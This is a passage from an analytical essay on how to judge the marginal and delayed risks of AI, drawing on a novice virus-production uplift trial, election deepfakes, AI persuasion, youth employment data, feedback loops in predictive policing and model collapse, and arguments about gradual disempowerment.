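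A developer deciding whether to make the 20th release can't undo the first 19, so refusing would prevent only the last 10% increase. The latest models are therefore the right baseline for its decision. A regulator who can make one rule for all 20 releases needs a different baseline, such as the risk in a fixed year before the first release. Publishing both comparisons would take little effort. The 6.7 illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a forecast, because defences may also improve between releases.

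### A trial with laboratory novices

Researchers can sometimes create the baseline by running an experiment instead of estimating it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did so to test the fear that AI will help untrained people make viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

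Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks. Because AI access was assigned at random, the internet group's results show roughly how the AI group would have done without AI. This is also the right baseline for measuring marginal risk, since it includes everything a novice could already find online.

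Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues report no statistically significant difference, but this doesn't show that the AI didn't help.

Chance could explain a result that isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the effect is zero. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. So the AI may have cut the success rate to about a quarter, or it may have more than doubled it. Only nine people succeeded, and two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher success rate.

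A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded than planned, and they calculated that the trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success was only about 36%.

Less demanding measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. When they pooled the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. However, they ran this analysis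 because the success rates turned out so low, so it deserves less trust than the outcome they registered in advance.

An official acting on this should first decide how large an increase would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it. For these models, the trial offers some reassurance to an official worried about a tenfold increase, but not to one who would act on a doubling.

### Why the trial can't speak for later models

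The estimate applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours' training in them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. Producing a virus requires every step to succeed, so help with one step raises the final success rate only as far as the other steps allow. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got the assembly of DNA wrong. If a later model corrected that weakness, the success rate could rise by much more than the model's average improvement would suggest. It could also hardly rise at all if novices lack manual skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

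The baseline has also changed. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep AI out of the internet group's searches, and hardly any novice now searches an internet without AI. The relevant comparison for a new model is with the older models that people can already use, but Hong and colleagues didn't make that comparison in this trial. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

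The trial also allows a rare check on how well experts judge such effects. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Both figures were far too high, so the respondents clearly underestimated how hard the work is. The trial doesn't clearly contradict their estimate of how much AI multiplies the chance of success, because the ratio they predicted, 2.25, lies inside its interval. Asking experts only about this multiplier may leave their error about the difficulty unnoticed, which matters because the number of extra people who succeed depends on both.

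Participants also had trouble imagining the alternative. Between weeks two and eight, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it helped.

### Fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and claimed that AI was amplifying it. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite this warning at the start of *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute to find out what had happened. (A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording made with AI.) They examined every case in WIRED magazine's collection of AI uses in that year's elections, and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

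Half of the 78 cases weren't deceptive. For each of the other 39, hiring an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert to make something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars, according to an estimate quoted in the magazine Reason. One supposed deepfake was in fact a video with a hired actor. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the demand for misinformation deserves more attention than the supply. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adding that people often share such material to show whose side they are on. He also told PolitiFact, for *Not the AI election*, that AI hadn't driven two of the main false stories before the American vote, one about people eating pets and the other about hurricane relief.

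The review compares AI fakes with what was possible without AI, a comparison the warnings tended to leave out. Fakes were cheap before AI, so the number of AI fakes is a poor measure of what AI added. But the review estimates what people *could* have done without AI, and the right baseline is what they *would* have done. In January 2024 a New Orleans street magician made a fake recording of President Biden's voice for automated phone calls. According to PolitiFact, he said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The political consultant who hired him could have paid an impersonator instead, but nobody knows whether he would have.

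A small difference in the cost of one item can also become large across many. The difference between $1 and $300 hardly matters to a campaign that wants a single recording, but 10,000 different recordings, each aimed at a different group of voters, would cost $10,000 at the lower price and $3 million at the higher one. A collection of known cases also can't include fakes that nobody recognized.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason why there were few deceptive fakes. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deceiving people could get them sued and damage their reputations. The consultant behind the Biden calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the stunt. If AI added little because fakes were already easy to make without it, weaker penalties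 would lead to more fakes with or without AI. But if penalties were holding back people who now have an easy tool, the small number of fakes that year is weaker evidence of what AI would do without those penalties.

### When the alternative is a human canvasser

Neither explanation covers AI systems that argue with voters directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. In written conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). The AI was also better at persuading people to give money to charity.

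The two figures have different baselines. Talking to an AI moves a voter about 12.8 points (6.9 + 5.9) compared with talking to nobody, but only 5.9 points more than talking to a canvasser. For most voters in most elections, the realistic alternative to a conversation with an AI is no conversation. Canvassers are scarce and paid by the hour, so the argument that a campaign could get the same thing without AI for a few hundred dollars applies to fake videos but not to long personal conversations.

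These experiments don't show that AI will swing elections. Participants had agreed to a conversation, while a voter can close the chat window. Opposing campaigns may also use the same systems and cancel out much of each other's effect. The experiments do, however, change how people can use the 2024 review. It is good evidence that AI fakes added little that year, but it is hardly evidence about persuasion by conversation, because it didn't examine that.

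### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists can't randomly assign AI to half of an economy, so to measure its effect on jobs they have to find a baseline in existing data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could take over.

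Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown at the same rate in the exposed jobs, it would be at 110% of its November 2022 level instead of 89%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been at that rate. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people into these jobs, not dismissed more of them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

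The 19% is the effect of AI only if, without AI, exposed jobs would have grown as fast as other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that they would have, and they call their findings descriptive rather than causal. The risk is *confounding*, which occurs when the groups differ in something besides the suspected cause that also affects the outcome.

The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose that the 4% came from the ward's records for the previous winter, when 70% of deteriorating patients fell ill on busy nights. Suppose also that without software, 5.5% of patients come to harm on busy nights and 0.5% on calm ones, which gives 0.7 × 5.5% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 4%. If only half of the patients fall ill on busy nights this year, the ward's rate without software would have been 3%. The software would then account for 0.1 percentage points of the reduction, and the quieter year for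 the other 1.0.

An analyst can deal with confounding by comparing only cases that match on the confounding factor, such as busy nights with other busy nights. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly hold characteristics of occupations constant. This table shows how much worse employment trends were for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Held constant | Difference in percentage points |
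|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 explains almost none of the gap, although it was an obvious possible cause. Controlling for education halves the gap, and the remaining difference is no longer statistically significant when all three factors are held constant.

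Whether to hold education constant depends on why graduates' jobs suffered. If the reason was unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, education is a confounder and −9.1 is the better figure. But language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. If that is why employers now want fewer young graduates, education is part of how AI affects employment, and holding it constant removes some of the effect the analyst wanted to measure. The payroll data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present both figures as the ends of a range.

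The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in this sample but only 2.2 in a large national survey, and the survey's gap could be zero. The ADP customers in the sample are larger firms than average.

### The case for remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the apparent effect of AI to working from home. Junior employees need supervision and learn by watching others. Both are harder at a distance, so firms with remote staff have reason to hire experienced people. The jobs that AI might take over are also largely the jobs that people can do at home. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both counts, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean that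 they were identical.

Lambert and Schindler gathered records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the share of new hires going to juniors had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations with well above average exposure to AI than in those with well below average exposure. The gap was nearly the same when they compared occupations by exposure to remote work instead. When they included both measures in one calculation, the gap predicted by remote work stayed about the same, while the gap predicted by AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

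Lambert and Schindler also looked at employers that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022, and found that these later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar employers that hadn't. They had no equally good record of which firms had adopted AI, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. Their AI measure is a guess at what models could do in a job, while their remote-work measure comes from what employers offered. When two causes overlap this much, a statistical analysis tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly bad to explain their result. They don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI on jobs.

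Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as the payroll data allowed but, unlike them, found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams define juniors differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use a seniority level that a data company infers from online CVs. A 24-year-old in a mid-level job therefore counts as junior only in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study. Differences like this may explain some of the disagreement, but nobody has yet shown how much.

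### What the timing shows

ChatGPT can't have started a decline in junior hiring that was already under way when it appeared. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work was the cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the decline to early 2022, based on Lambert and Schindler's chart. Lambert and Schindler themselves place the break in late 2022, so the six-month gap may depend on how one reads a bumpy line. Using separate data, the New York Fed finds that unemployment among young people began to rise before AI was widely used.

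AI might have caused the later decline even if it didn't cause the early one. In the payroll data, exposed jobs for young people boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground, and by November 2022 they were back at about their 2018 and 2019 position. They then fell about another 17 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, which a return to normal would not explain. The gap on the main measure grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after the move to remote work. This favours a growing cause, such as AI, though a slow reaction to remote work could produce the same pattern.

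The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes it as a sign that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This rise shows that something other than AI has been hurting young workers, but AI could still have added to the harm for graduates. Similarly, a rise in injuries on every ward of a hospital wouldn't rule out harm from software used on one of them.

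### What would separate the two explanations

The most useful jobs for separating the effects of AI from those of remote work are much more exposed to one than the other. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have fairly high exposure to AI but mostly have to come in to work. Family therapists can work remotely, but AI can take over relatively little of what they do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, both among jobs that people can do at home and among jobs that they can't. Remote work can't easily explain the second result. Unfortunately, few jobs differ this way (only two jobs suited to remote work are in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI), and banking apps may have been replacing tellers anyway.

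*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures exposure by what people studied, using the jobs that graduates of each subject typically went into before AI spread, so nobody's exposure can be a result of AI. On its own, this measure won't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because a degree in computer science leads to jobs with a lot of both.

Better evidence would come from employers that changed either their use of AI or their remote work policy, but not both, for reasons unrelated to junior hiring. If a company introduces AI in some offices a year before the rest because their contracts expire at different times, and AI reduces junior hiring, then hiring should fall in the early offices first. If remote work was to blame, junior hiring should recover at a company that calls its staff back to the office without changing its AI tools.

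That second test is harder to interpret because remote work and AI may be partly joint causes. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work made it easier for AI to take over junior jobs by breaking them into written, self-contained tasks that a machine can do. If so, ending either might bring some of those jobs back. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019. AI's share could still be more than 36%, because shares of joint causes can add up to more than 100%, as they did at the hospital. To find out whether the two causes work together, researchers would need records from four kinds of employer: those with both remote work and AI, those with only remote work, those with only AI, and those with neither.

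## Losing sight of delayed and indirect effects

A comparison with the baseline holds only for the effects that somebody counted, over the period when they counted them. The hospital's software spared 11 patients in every 1,000 when it was new, but that figure doesn't show what the software will do after a year. An effect can go unnoticed because it occurs many steps away from its cause, because it takes a long time to appear, or because it changes its own cause, which creates a *feedback loop*. In one such loop, a nurse stops checking the software's ranking because it has usually been right, which makes the software's next mistake more dangerous.

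### Do effects fade with distance?

The psychologist Peter White had people read about a simple food web, the network of who eats whom in a habitat, and judge how a disturbance in one place would affect the rest. White (1997), in *Naive ecology*, reported that participants consistently expected effects to weaken as they spread from the disturbance. He called this the *dissipation effect* and noted that real food webs don't typically behave this way.

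In *The dissipation effect*, White (1999) found that neither providing a diagram of the food web nor asking about changes after 10 years instead of 1 weakened the effect. The effect depended on the structure of the web rather than the number of links between two species, so "distance" is a loose term here. It was strongest in judgments about the period soon after a disturbance. That is partly reasonable, because the disturbance may not have reached the more distant species yet, but some of the effect remained in judgments about much later periods. In three further experiments, White ruled out the explanation that people are merely less confident about distant effects. He warned that the habit may lead people to damage the environment unintentionally.

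Whether it is a mistake to expect effects to fade with distance depends on the system. Researchers including Dunne, Barabási and Martinez noted in 2002 that strong effects rarely travel more than three links through a real food web, so the expectation is partly right. But they also found that more than 95% of the species in a large food web are typically within three links of each other, so an effect can reach almost every species before it fades. Organizations that rely on the same software can be just as closely connected, as when CrowdStrike's faulty update directly affected 8.5 million computers.

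Learning more about a chain can also make it seem weaker. Stephan (2021) describes seven experiments in which people first learned how often a cause and its effect occurred together, and some then learned about the steps in between. Those who knew the steps judged the connection to be weaker, although everyone had the same data on the cause and effect. The forecasters in Istanbul seemed to do the opposite when they gave a higher probability to a diplomatic break after the question supplied an invasion to explain it. But they were judging a story without data, whereas Stephan's participants had seen the frequencies. Filling in the steps of a route to harm could make the route seem either more or less likely to a safety team. If the team has data on how often the first event leads to the last, it should trust those data over its impression of the chain.

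In a related study, Stephan, Engelmann and Waldmann (2023) found that the more effects a cause has, the weaker people tend to judge its link to each one, as if the cause were a fluid running through pipes. This happened with causes and effects that vary by degree, but not with ones that are simply present or absent. Such reasoning works for a budget, which runs out, but a flaw in a language model is no weaker in the hundredth company that uses the model than in the first.

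These participants weren't AI developers, but some evidence suggests that expertise only partly prevents such errors. According to research reviewed in *Simplifying Causal Complexity* (Grotzer and Tutwiler, 2014), people assume by default that causes act directly, in one direction, and without much delay. Experts see more of a system's structure than novices do, but they also fall back on these assumptions. Grotzer and Tutwiler cite the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who watched experts manage simulated systems and analysed the Chernobyl operators' decisions. The operators treated the reactor's behaviour as a series of separate events, although the reactor was still responding to their earlier actions.

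### Ordering too much beer

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) measured how badly people handle delays, using a game in which four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Every week, each player fills incoming orders and places an order with the next player up the chain. Orders and deliveries each take weeks to arrive. Each week, storing a case of beer costs $0.50 and owing a customer a case costs $1. Customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the 36-week game.

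Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, who included business students and executives. The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the $204 it would have incurred with a simple ordering rule. The change in customer demand caused larger swings in orders further up the supply chain. Retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week and factories' at 32, although customers never bought more than eight.

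The players ordered too much because they forgot about beer that was already on its way. A player who was short of beer ordered more, was still short the next week because nothing had arrived, and ordered more again. Sterman estimated that players gave the beer on order only about a third of the weight they should have. Then everything arrived at once. Afterwards most players blamed the customers, and when Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they drew a line that went up and down.

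A hospital could make the same mistake when fixing a problem. Suppose nurses start a new checking routine in March that takes three months to become a habit. If injuries haven't fallen by April, the board may add a second routine, and in May a third. By summer the nurses have three routines and skip parts of each. The board would probably conclude that the nurses were careless, just as the players concluded that the customers were fickle.

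### When is the shop fullest?

Long delays make harms hard to trace, partly because many harms accumulate and people are surprisingly poor at reasoning about accumulation. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman (2009) discuss a test that uses a graph with two lines, one showing how many people enter a department store each minute and the other how many leave. More people enter than leave until minute 13, when the lines cross, and after that more leave than enter. The store is therefore fullest at minute 13 and emptiest at the end, after 30 minutes.

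Nearly all of about 170 students at MIT's business school could say when the most people entered a store, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, and only about three in ten could say when it was emptiest. A common wrong answer for when it was fullest was the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. The store was filling fastest then, but it kept filling for several more minutes. Cronin and colleagues call this the *correlation heuristic*, the assumption that a total rises and falls together with the flows that feed it.

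In a series of experiments, trouble reading graphs, an unfamiliar setting and lack of motivation all failed to explain the mistakes. Many of the people who made them had strong technical training, so this result should apply to AI researchers better than most of the psychology research does. However, the experiments used a puzzle that takes only a few minutes. An engineer with a spreadsheet can add up the figures correctly, but only if she realizes that the question calls for a sum.

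### A year on the ward

The same confusion can hide a problem at the hospital. At first, 2.9% of deteriorating patients are harmed with the software in use, compared with the 4% expected without it. Over the next year, the nurses come to rely on the ranking, so they fail to overrule a miss 95% of the time on busy nights (up from 80%) and 50% of the time on calm ones (up from 20%). The ward also begins to admit different kinds of patients, whom the software ranks less accurately, so the software's miss rate rises from 10% to 12%. Second checks are missing as often as before, 70% of the time when the ward is busy and 10% when it is calm.

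On busy nights, the harm rate is now 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 8.0%. On calm nights it is 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.6%. The average of the two is 4.3%. If 4% is still the right baseline, patients are now worse off than they would be without the software. Nobody made a mistake at launch, and a careful assessment in the first month would have approved the software.

| | Software misses | Nurse fails, busy nights | Nurse fails, calm nights | Patients harmed |
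|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 80% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Only the nurses change | 10% | 95% | 50% | 3.6% |
| Only the patients change | 12% | 80% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Both change | 12% | 95% | 50% | 4.3% |

Neither change alone would push harm above 4%. If the software's supplier studied the new patients and the head nurse studied the staff's habits, each could correctly report that the problem they studied would, by itself, still leave the ward safer than it used to be.

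A yearly report wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose both changes happen at a steady pace and 1,000 patients deteriorate during the year. About 36 of them come to harm, compared with an expected 40 without the software, so the hospital can truthfully announce that the software spared four patients in its first year. But the rate of harm passed 4% during the tenth month, and from then on the software did more harm than good. The total number of patients spared peaked at that point and then began to fall. If the rates stay at their year-end levels, the total won't reach zero until about two and a half years after launch.

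The 4% may be out of date. Patients who are hard for the software to rank may be hard for nurses to rank too, in which case more than 4% would now come to harm without it. Nurses who have relied on a ranking for a year may also be worse at working without one. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, doctors had started using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign the AI at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. If the nurses have lost skill, switching the software off wouldn't return the ward to its earlier performance, at least for a while.

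### Sending the police where the police have been

Reliance on the ranking is a kind of feedback loop that people find hard to see. In *How does the Human Mind Think and Learn about Feedback Loops?*, Kastens and Shipley (2023) list several tendencies that make such loops hard to recognize. People notice more easily that two things rise together than that one falls as the other rises, and they give too much weight to what is present compared with what is absent. On the ward, checking gets worse as the software's record improves, and the only sign is that nurses raise fewer objections.

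The best-known feedback loop in the literature on AI harm comes from predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to suggest where to send patrols. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They found that it would have sent police mostly to neighbourhoods where they had already recorded many drug offences, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread.

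Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) explained how this could get worse over time in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They imagined a city with two neighbourhoods, A and B, and an urn that contains a ball for each recorded crime, labelled with the place where it happened. Every morning the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood on its label and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball with the same label. Let p be the share of balls labelled A, and let a and b be the probabilities that a day's patrol discovers a crime in A and in B. With N balls in the urn, the expected change in p after one day is

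p(1 − p)(a − b) / (N + 1)

If a is larger than b, this is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so A's share tends to rise towards 100%. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 55% of days in A and on 50% of days in B. A fair division would send the police to A about 52% of the time. In the model, they eventually spend nearly all their time there, and the records seem to justify it because hardly anyone is looking for crime in B. If the two probabilities are equal, the formula gives zero and the share settles at a random value. If the model starts with one ball for each neighbourhood, the share is as likely to settle near 90% as near 50%.

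Ensign and colleagues also worked out a correction in which the police count a crime discovered in A only with probability 1 − p, and one discovered in B only with probability p. Discoveries then count for less in the place where the police look more often, and A's share settles at the fair 52%. Reports from residents weaken the runaway effect, but don't remove it without such a correction.

The mathematics proves that the loop exists in the model, but doesn't show how strong it is in a real city, where patrols may deter crime and police commanders may ignore the software. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, 2018) reported a randomized trial in Los Angeles. Officers received patrol maps from an algorithm on some days and from human analysts on others, and the ethnic mix of those arrested didn't differ significantly between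 the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold such software. More importantly, a trial that switches methods from day to day can't detect a loop that builds up over years, and the human analysts also worked from past crime records.

Later work also found that removing the feedback loop may not stop predictive policing from sending police to the wrong places. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021) simulated a system for Bogotá that learned only from crimes reported by victims, so patrols couldn't affect the records. Because victims in some districts report a smaller share of crimes, the system moved its predicted hotspots away from high-crime districts with low reporting rates.

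A similar case has since appeared in language models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare kinds of content gradually disappear when each model learns from the previous model's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this doesn't happen if developers keep the original human data and add the new output to it. In both examples, information from outside the loop limits the damage, so it may help to check how much outside information still enters any given loop.

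### What AI researchers write about consequences

Broader impact statements provide direct evidence of how often AI researchers consider the later effects of their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required one with every paper. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of these statements, picked at random from 1,899 papers.

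Only 31 of the 300 statements (10.3%) mentioned when the consequences might occur, and these rarely went further than distinguishing immediate from long-term effects. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, bias in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on work in 6.3%. Some authors said there would be no negative effects, and 9% indicated that their work was too theoretical to have any foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences.

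Even statements that mentioned an effect often left out what it would lead to. Several authors wrote that a faster method would save energy, which is true if people keep doing the same amount of computing. If cheaper computing leads them to do more, the saving shrinks or disappears. One group of authors did consider a further effect, warning that cheaper devices for running neural networks could make surveillance worse. Another group reasoned that its method only improved on existing capabilities, so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse them. That may have been true of the one paper, but people who reasoned this way about every paper would accept 20 small increases in risk, one after another.

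These statements are a poor record of what the authors thought. Most were about 100 words long, and the official guidance offered a ready-made sentence for work with no foreseeable consequences. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most had spent less than two hours on theirs, and suspect that authors generally wrote the statements at the end of their projects, too late to change anything.

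Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or a related area. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already experienced some. None looked for such consequences in advance as a regular part of research. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

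The researchers failed to investigate delayed effects partly because they had no procedure to follow and universities reward fast publication. Some relied on the ethics board that approves research on human participants, although US rules tell such boards not to consider effects on society at large. Junior researchers assumed their supervisors would spot any problem, and several researchers thought that good intentions made harm unlikely. A belief that delayed effects are small played little part. Many also described their work as an early step that others would build on, but none could say at what stage somebody should start investigating the consequences. If everyone in a long chain of research leaves this to someone later, nobody investigates until a product is in use.

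One researcher learned this from a demonstration system meant as a minor accompaniment to a paper. People trying to break the system sent it more than a million hostile inputs, and the researcher spent nights repairing it and answering critics. Of the 18 researchers who had seen unintended consequences, 13 said that these had affected their later research decisions.

The interviews covered academics, not staff at the companies that build the largest models, which have safety teams and lawyers. In a more recent study of people closer to deployment, *Farsight* (2024), Zijie Wang and colleagues gave 42 people who build prototypes with language models a tool that shows them possible harms while they work. Participants said it led them to think about users and look beyond the most immediate harms. This fits the interviews, since it suggests that people can think of later effects when something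 in their routine prompts them to. However, these comments aren't evidence that the participants' products became safer.

### What experts say when somebody asks

Experts rate diffuse and slow risks highly when researchers give them a list of risks to assess. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and the three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts assessed those of the 24 risks in which they had relevant knowledge. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or a global collapse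 of democracy.

Power centralization, the concentration of power and resources among those who control AI, ranked fourth for severity, with an average score of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it, including weapons and cyberattacks, all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organizations and governments carry on as they are (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). They still gave it an 11% chance with practical countermeasures. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it, which makes centralization self-reinforcing.

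This seems to conflict with the NeurIPS statements, where slow social effects were rare. The difference is probably because the Delphi panel worked from a list, while the NeurIPS authors had to think of effects themselves. The mechanics differed in a similar way, since some had a diagram that included the ignition and others had one that left it out. The panel also consisted of AI risk specialists judging the whole field in 2025, whereas the NeurIPS authors were each judging one paper in 2020. Some panel members had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. The panel's probabilities are therefore better evidence of what AI risk specialists take seriously than of what will happen.

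The study's results also hint that gradual harm remains hard to rate even with a list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, the nurses' problem in the hospital example, ranked eighth when all the experts named their top three concerns, but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had concerns that the severity scale didn't fully capture. They also acknowledge that the scale's thresholds are easier to picture for an attack than for a gradual social change. A five-year limit also makes slow risks look less severe, because some of their harm would come later.

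### Harm that builds up without a decisive event

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that the worst outcome could arrive gradually. In *Two types of AI existential risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to cope. She describes a future in which AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations reinforce one another for years. Then a shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as a large cyberattack on power grids, causes a collapse.

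If this happened, an investigator would very probably call the cyberattack the cause, because it came last, broke a norm, and was the most abnormal event of the year. The investigator would treat the years of erosion as background, although the attack would have done limited damage without them. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore matters most for prevention, because a safety team that looks only for events large enough to cause a catastrophe by themselves would miss every step of this sequence.

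*Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without a sudden shock or any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both need a degree of consent. AI systems could gradually take over this work, and each firm or government would have a sensible reason to let them, since its rivals were doing the same. As the need for people declined, strikes, boycotts and perhaps even votes would become less effective. Those who gained economic power could use it to change laws and public opinion, which would speed up the process.

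The weakest step in this argument is probably the claim that people's power depends on their being needed. Pensioners do little paid work but still have a lot of political influence in many countries, because they have the right to vote and use it. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Many of them depend little on their citizens' taxes and give little weight to their wishes, but Norway has remained a democracy with some of the largest oil revenues in Europe. However, its institutions were strong before it found oil, and Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI would put pressure on institutions everywhere at once.

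Both arguments are also hard to test. Almost any bad news about jobs, trust or surveillance fits them, and a decade without a catastrophe wouldn't refute them. They would be easier to assess if their proponents named quantities that should change first, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, and said how much these would have to change before the danger became serious. But the small size of each step is no reason to rule the arguments out. Grotzer and Tutwiler list the belief that small actions have small effects as typical of novices, and two changes that each looked tolerable made the ward more dangerous than it had been without software.

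### Are distant effects too uncertain to act on?

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that nobody should base decisions on effects many steps away. The philosopher James Lenman (2000) argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* that the consequences of an action spread so far and so unpredictably that we can't know most of them. A regulator who restricts a product because of what it might do to democracy in 15 years is relying on a guess, and the restriction also has distant effects that are just as hard to predict.

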